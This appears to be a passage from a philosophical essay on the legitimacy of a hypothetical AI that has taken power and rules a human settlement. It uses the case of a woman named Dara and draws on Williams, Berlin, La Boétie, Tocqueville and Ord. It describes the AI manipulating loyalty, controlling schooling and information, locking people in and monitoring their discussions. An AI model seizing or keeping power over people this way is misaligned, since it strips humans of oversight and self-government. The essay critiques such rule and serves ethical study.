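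An AI might govern Dara's settlement gently and the next one harshly, and Dara might become loyal to it out of relief. If the AI never intended to win her loyalty this way, Aytac's condition would probably excuse it. If it treated the neighbours harshly in order to impress her, it would be manipulating her, and the condition would not excuse it. An AI that could predict how people would react could not easily claim that their loyalty was an accident. Even if it was an accident, and Aytac's condition cleared the AI of dominating Dara by this means, relief at not being one of the neighbours would still be a bad reason to think that the AI has a right to rule.

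### The principle applied to Dara

The principle applies most clearly to the Dara whose schooling the AI arranged. The AI chose her teachers, kept her in their classes and benefits from what they taught her. The AI could answer the charge only if the school had also taught her how to check what she was taught and had let her hear from people who rejected it.

The Dara who tried to leave at 16 may not accept any justification. She lost interest in leaving, but that doesn't mean she decided the AI was right to stop her. A prisoner can give up planning his escape and still think the court was wrong. So the AI cannot cite her indifference as approval. Or she may have come to think the AI was right, perhaps because that was easier than feeling helpless. In that case the locked gates produced her belief, so it does not count in the AI's favor.

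The Dara who has never encountered the idea of another life probably has no opinion on whether the AI's rule is just. Williams discusses similar people in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers have dulled their thinking so much that they never ask the question. He thinks a version of the principle condemns those rulers, though he doubts that their subjects suffer from false consciousness, since so little of their consciousness is involved. The same version would condemn the AI if it hid the idea of another life from Dara. If her great-grandparents gave up hope and the idea then died out, her lack of an opinion is more like one of Aytac's side effects. In either case, the AI cannot cite her acceptance to justify its rule, because she has never considered whether to accept that rule.

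The Dara who studied life outside may pass the principle's test. If her books were honest and she could have reached the opposite conclusion, the AI's power did not produce her opinion, which is then some evidence that a thoughtful person can find its rule acceptable. But the principle only identifies acceptance that does not count, and acceptance that passes may still not be enough to justify a ruler. Williams thinks that a state must offer a justification to every subject, so Dara cannot accept the AI's rule on behalf of the neighbour who is only pretending to be content. Her belief that the rule is just also does not amount to consent if she was never able to refuse it.

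### Appeals to people's real interests

Discounting Dara's acceptance can lead us to ignore what she says and ask instead what she would want if she could see clearly. Berlin feared that a ruler who claims to speak for people's higher selves against their lower ones could "bully, oppress, torture in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. He added that rulers sometimes treat a person's true self as part of something larger, such as a race, a church, a state or a society that includes the dead and the unborn. An AI could tell Dara that her real interest was the survival of humanity over the next million years, and that her wish for a child mattered little by comparison.

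A would-be liberator could make the same mistake. He might say that the real Dara was the girl at the gates, that the woman in the orchard was the AI's creation, and that he was therefore entitled to burn down the orchard and march her to the coast. He would be doing to her what the AI did when she was 16, but in the opposite direction.

The critical theory principle removes one of the AI's defences, but it doesn't permit the liberator to force Dara to leave. Nor does it show that she secretly wants to. She may not, and even if she does, forcing her would need a separate justification. The liberator could reject the AI's claim to authority and still let her stay in the orchard if she wished, provided he opened the gates.

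Williams does say that disadvantaged people have an interest in not being in another's power, especially a power they do not recognise. This claim is much more modest than a complete account of how they ought to live, and a liberator who relied on it would mainly have to tell them the truth. Berlin's warning still applies if the liberator tries to do more.

Even telling people the truth can require taking resources from them. On Christman's view of positive liberty, forcing a woman to live differently can never make her freer, but a government might pay for public education and a wider range of activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this would use resources people might have spent in other ways. If a liberator took a tenth of the orchard's harvest to run a library, Dara could reasonably complain that she had never asked for one. Her objection would be real but minor compared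 with a complaint about torture.

### Deliberating with the people concerned

Serene Khader proposed a way to act on suspected adaptive preferences without overruling the people who have them. A development worker might notice, for example, that the women in a village eat last and get the least food. Khader would have the worker treat this as a reason to talk to the women, not as proof that their judgement is faulty. The worker assumes that people generally want their own basic flourishing, and asks the women what they value, what prevents them from getting it and what they would lose if things changed. The women then help decide what to do. The worker may learn that she misunderstood them, or that they would eat more if their husbands did not punish them for it.

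A visitor to Dara's settlement could do the same. He might find that she cared little about the coast but would like a say in who could have children, and start there. This would respect her more than a rescue would, and would protect him from acting on a mistake. But it requires someone who can talk to her safely and has some power to change her situation, and there might be no such visitor if one AI ruled everywhere.

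The AI could lead the discussion itself. It would know more than anyone about the settlement and could carry out whatever people agreed on. But it would be judging a complaint against itself, and it would have taught Dara most of the words she used to make that complaint. A second AI would help only if the first did not control it.

Dara's neighbours might do better, because they know her and would have to live with the results. But most of them had the same teachers, and those with the most to say might be pretending to be content. Williams observes that when a fairly closed society starts to question itself, the influence often comes from outside. In AI custody, the last outsiders might be people who lived before the takeover. They could leave books for Dara's generation, but the AI would control access to them.

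This makes Khader's proposal harder to use but not worthless. An AI that wanted an honest answer could let the neighbours meet without listening in on them, give them the old books, and carry out some of their decisions even when it disagreed. Nobody could make it keep a promise to do these things, and the neighbours would be right to wonder whether it was listening anyway. Their discussion might still show what they wanted changed, even though they could not force the AI to change it.

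### How contentment could keep a ruler in power

If people who dislike a ruler eventually bring it down, people who are content may leave their descendants under it for longer. In his sixteenth-century essay on voluntary servitude, translated as *Anti-Dictator*, Étienne de La Boétie asked why millions of people obey a single tyrant. He thought the main reason was custom. The first generation submits because it has to, but the next, "born under the yoke", does willingly what its parents were forced to do. He compared such people to someone born during a country's six-month night, who would not long for the sun unless somebody told him about it.

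He thought that people who had never seen freedom deserved pity and forgiveness, and Dara could hardly be at fault for not missing what nobody had shown her. He also wrote that custom fails to win over a few people, who always feel the yoke and would invent liberty even if it had vanished from the earth. They achieve little because the tyrant keeps them from speaking freely, so they do not know of one another.

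La Boétie's remedy was for people to stop cooperating. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and depends on his subjects to spy, fight and farm for him. If they refuse, he falls without anyone having to attack him. On this argument, contentment matters politically because willing subjects supply the ruler's strength. But an AI could use cameras and machines instead of people. If the people of Dara's settlement refused to do anything at all, the AI would still control the gates and the food. Their refusal would matter only if the AI depended on their work, as it would in Thompson's model of an AI that taxes people's output, or in A. Nobody's story of people kept to repair an AI's machines.

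Writing in 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville described in *Democracy in America* another way he feared a mild ruler could last. He imagined a government that would look after people's safety, pleasures and work, and spare them "all the trouble of living". It would be like a parent who kept children from ever growing up. It would seldom force anyone to act, but by deciding countless small matters for people, it would gradually wear out their ability to decide for themselves, leaving them unable to choose good leaders or run free institutions. Tocqueville expected them either to create freer institutions or to submit to a single master again.

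So even if the AI broke down, its former subjects might soon look for another ruler. La Boétie's subjects don't wish to be free, while Tocqueville's are out of practice at governing themselves. Dara could have either problem without the other. If the AI let the settlement run its own school and settle its own quarrels, people might be perfectly content and still able to govern themselves. Tocqueville was making a prediction, though, and had no such society to study. East Germans held a free election within months of the border opening, but they had a neighbouring democracy to copy.

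Dara's AI answers to nobody, and he also considered that kind of guardian far worse than an elected one. An elected guardian would still weaken people, but they could at least feel that they were obeying themselves.

A ruler may also want contentment for its own sake. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that most men wanted a wife who was "not a forced slave but a willing one". Other masters relied on fear, he wrote, but men wanted affection as well as obedience, so they used education to teach girls that submission was their nature. An AI that liked human approval would have the same motive. It might make people content even if they could not threaten it, and their contentment would then do nothing to keep it in power.

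Mill also observed that people under a long-established power first complain about how the ruler uses it, not about the power itself. The first sign of trouble in Dara's settlement might therefore be a complaint that the AI had unfairly refused one couple a child. The people who made it could still be sincerely content with the AI's rule in general. Such contentment might delay a revolt without preventing it.

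### Less suffering for longer

A simple model can show when contentment does more harm than good. Let p be the probability that the AI's rule ends in any one generation. If p is the same for every generation, the rule lasts 1/p generations on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. If each generation suffers an amount S, the expected total suffering is S/p.

Suppose that discontented people suffer 10 units per generation. In each generation, there is a 4 per cent chance that they overthrow the AI and a 1 per cent chance that its rule ends for some other reason, such as a breakdown. The total chance that its rule ends in a given generation, p, is therefore 0.05. If the people are content, they suffer only 2 units per generation, but they never revolt, so p falls to 0.01.

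| Subjects | Could a revolt succeed? | Suffering per generation | p | Expected generations | Expected total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontented | Yes | 10 | 0.05 | 20 | 200 |
| Contented | Yes | 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 200 |
| Discontented | No | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Contented | No | 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 200 |

Suppose a revolt could succeed, and contentment makes each generation suffer a fifth as much but makes the rule last five times as long. At 25 years to a generation, the rule lasts 2,500 years instead of 500. Total suffering is then the same with or without contentment. Contentment would reduce the total if it lengthened the rule by a factor of less than five, and increase it if the factor were more than five.

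If no revolt could succeed, p does not depend on how people feel, so contentment no longer has this drawback and reduces the total from 1,000 to 200. Strictly speaking, this case applies in AI custody, but people might not know whether the AI was impossible to remove. A ruler that seemed invincible could have a weakness that only determined opponents would find, and contented people would not look for it.

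The totals leave out losses people don't feel, such as the loss of control over their own lives. If this loss adds 3 units per generation, the totals when a revolt could succeed become 13 × 20 = 260 for discontented subjects and 5 × 100 = 500 for contented ones. Contentment would then be worse overall, although everyone who lived with it would feel better. When no revolt could succeed, contentment would still be better, with a total of 500 against 1,300 for discontent.

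The model also counts every ending as good, though a failed revolt might lead the AI to kill everybody, and a successful one might leave people without food. It also gives no basis for deciding who should suffer. When the totals are equal, discontent puts all the suffering on the first 20 generations, on average, and spares those who come later. A liberator who spread discontent on purpose would make Dara unhappy for the sake of people not yet born, much like the AI's appeal to humanity's distant future. He would need a good reason to think that a revolt could succeed, and even then he ought to ask her first.

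### A dystopia that people want

If nothing could end the AI's rule, people would have lost every alternative future. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts being locked into a terrible world as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. According to a summary on the discussion site EA Forum, he divides such worlds into undesired dystopias, which nobody wants, enforced dystopias, which some people want and force on the others, and desired dystopias, which most people want.

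Dara's settlement might look like an enforced dystopia to the first generation and a desired one to their great-grandchildren, even if its gates and rules stayed the same. This change in attitude could make escape less likely if people could still revolt, but not if the AI was already impossible to remove. Whether the great-grandchildren's dystopia is a desired one would depend on what counts as wanting it, because people who have never thought of leaving do not desire to stay in the same way as someone who has compared the alternatives.

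The EA Forum illustrates the idea with a different case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which uploaded minds or AI agents gradually take over everything, but none of them is conscious. They might insist that their lives are worth living, but there would be nobody whose life could go well or badly. Dara's world differs because she is conscious and enjoys her life.

Whether this society is a dystopia depends on how much value it lacks. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia even if all 20,000 people had excellent lives, because the rest of the universe's resources could have supported vastly more happiness. Someone who cared mainly about preventing suffering might think it a fairly good outcome. Berlin would worry if either of them acted on their judgement without asking the people who lived there.
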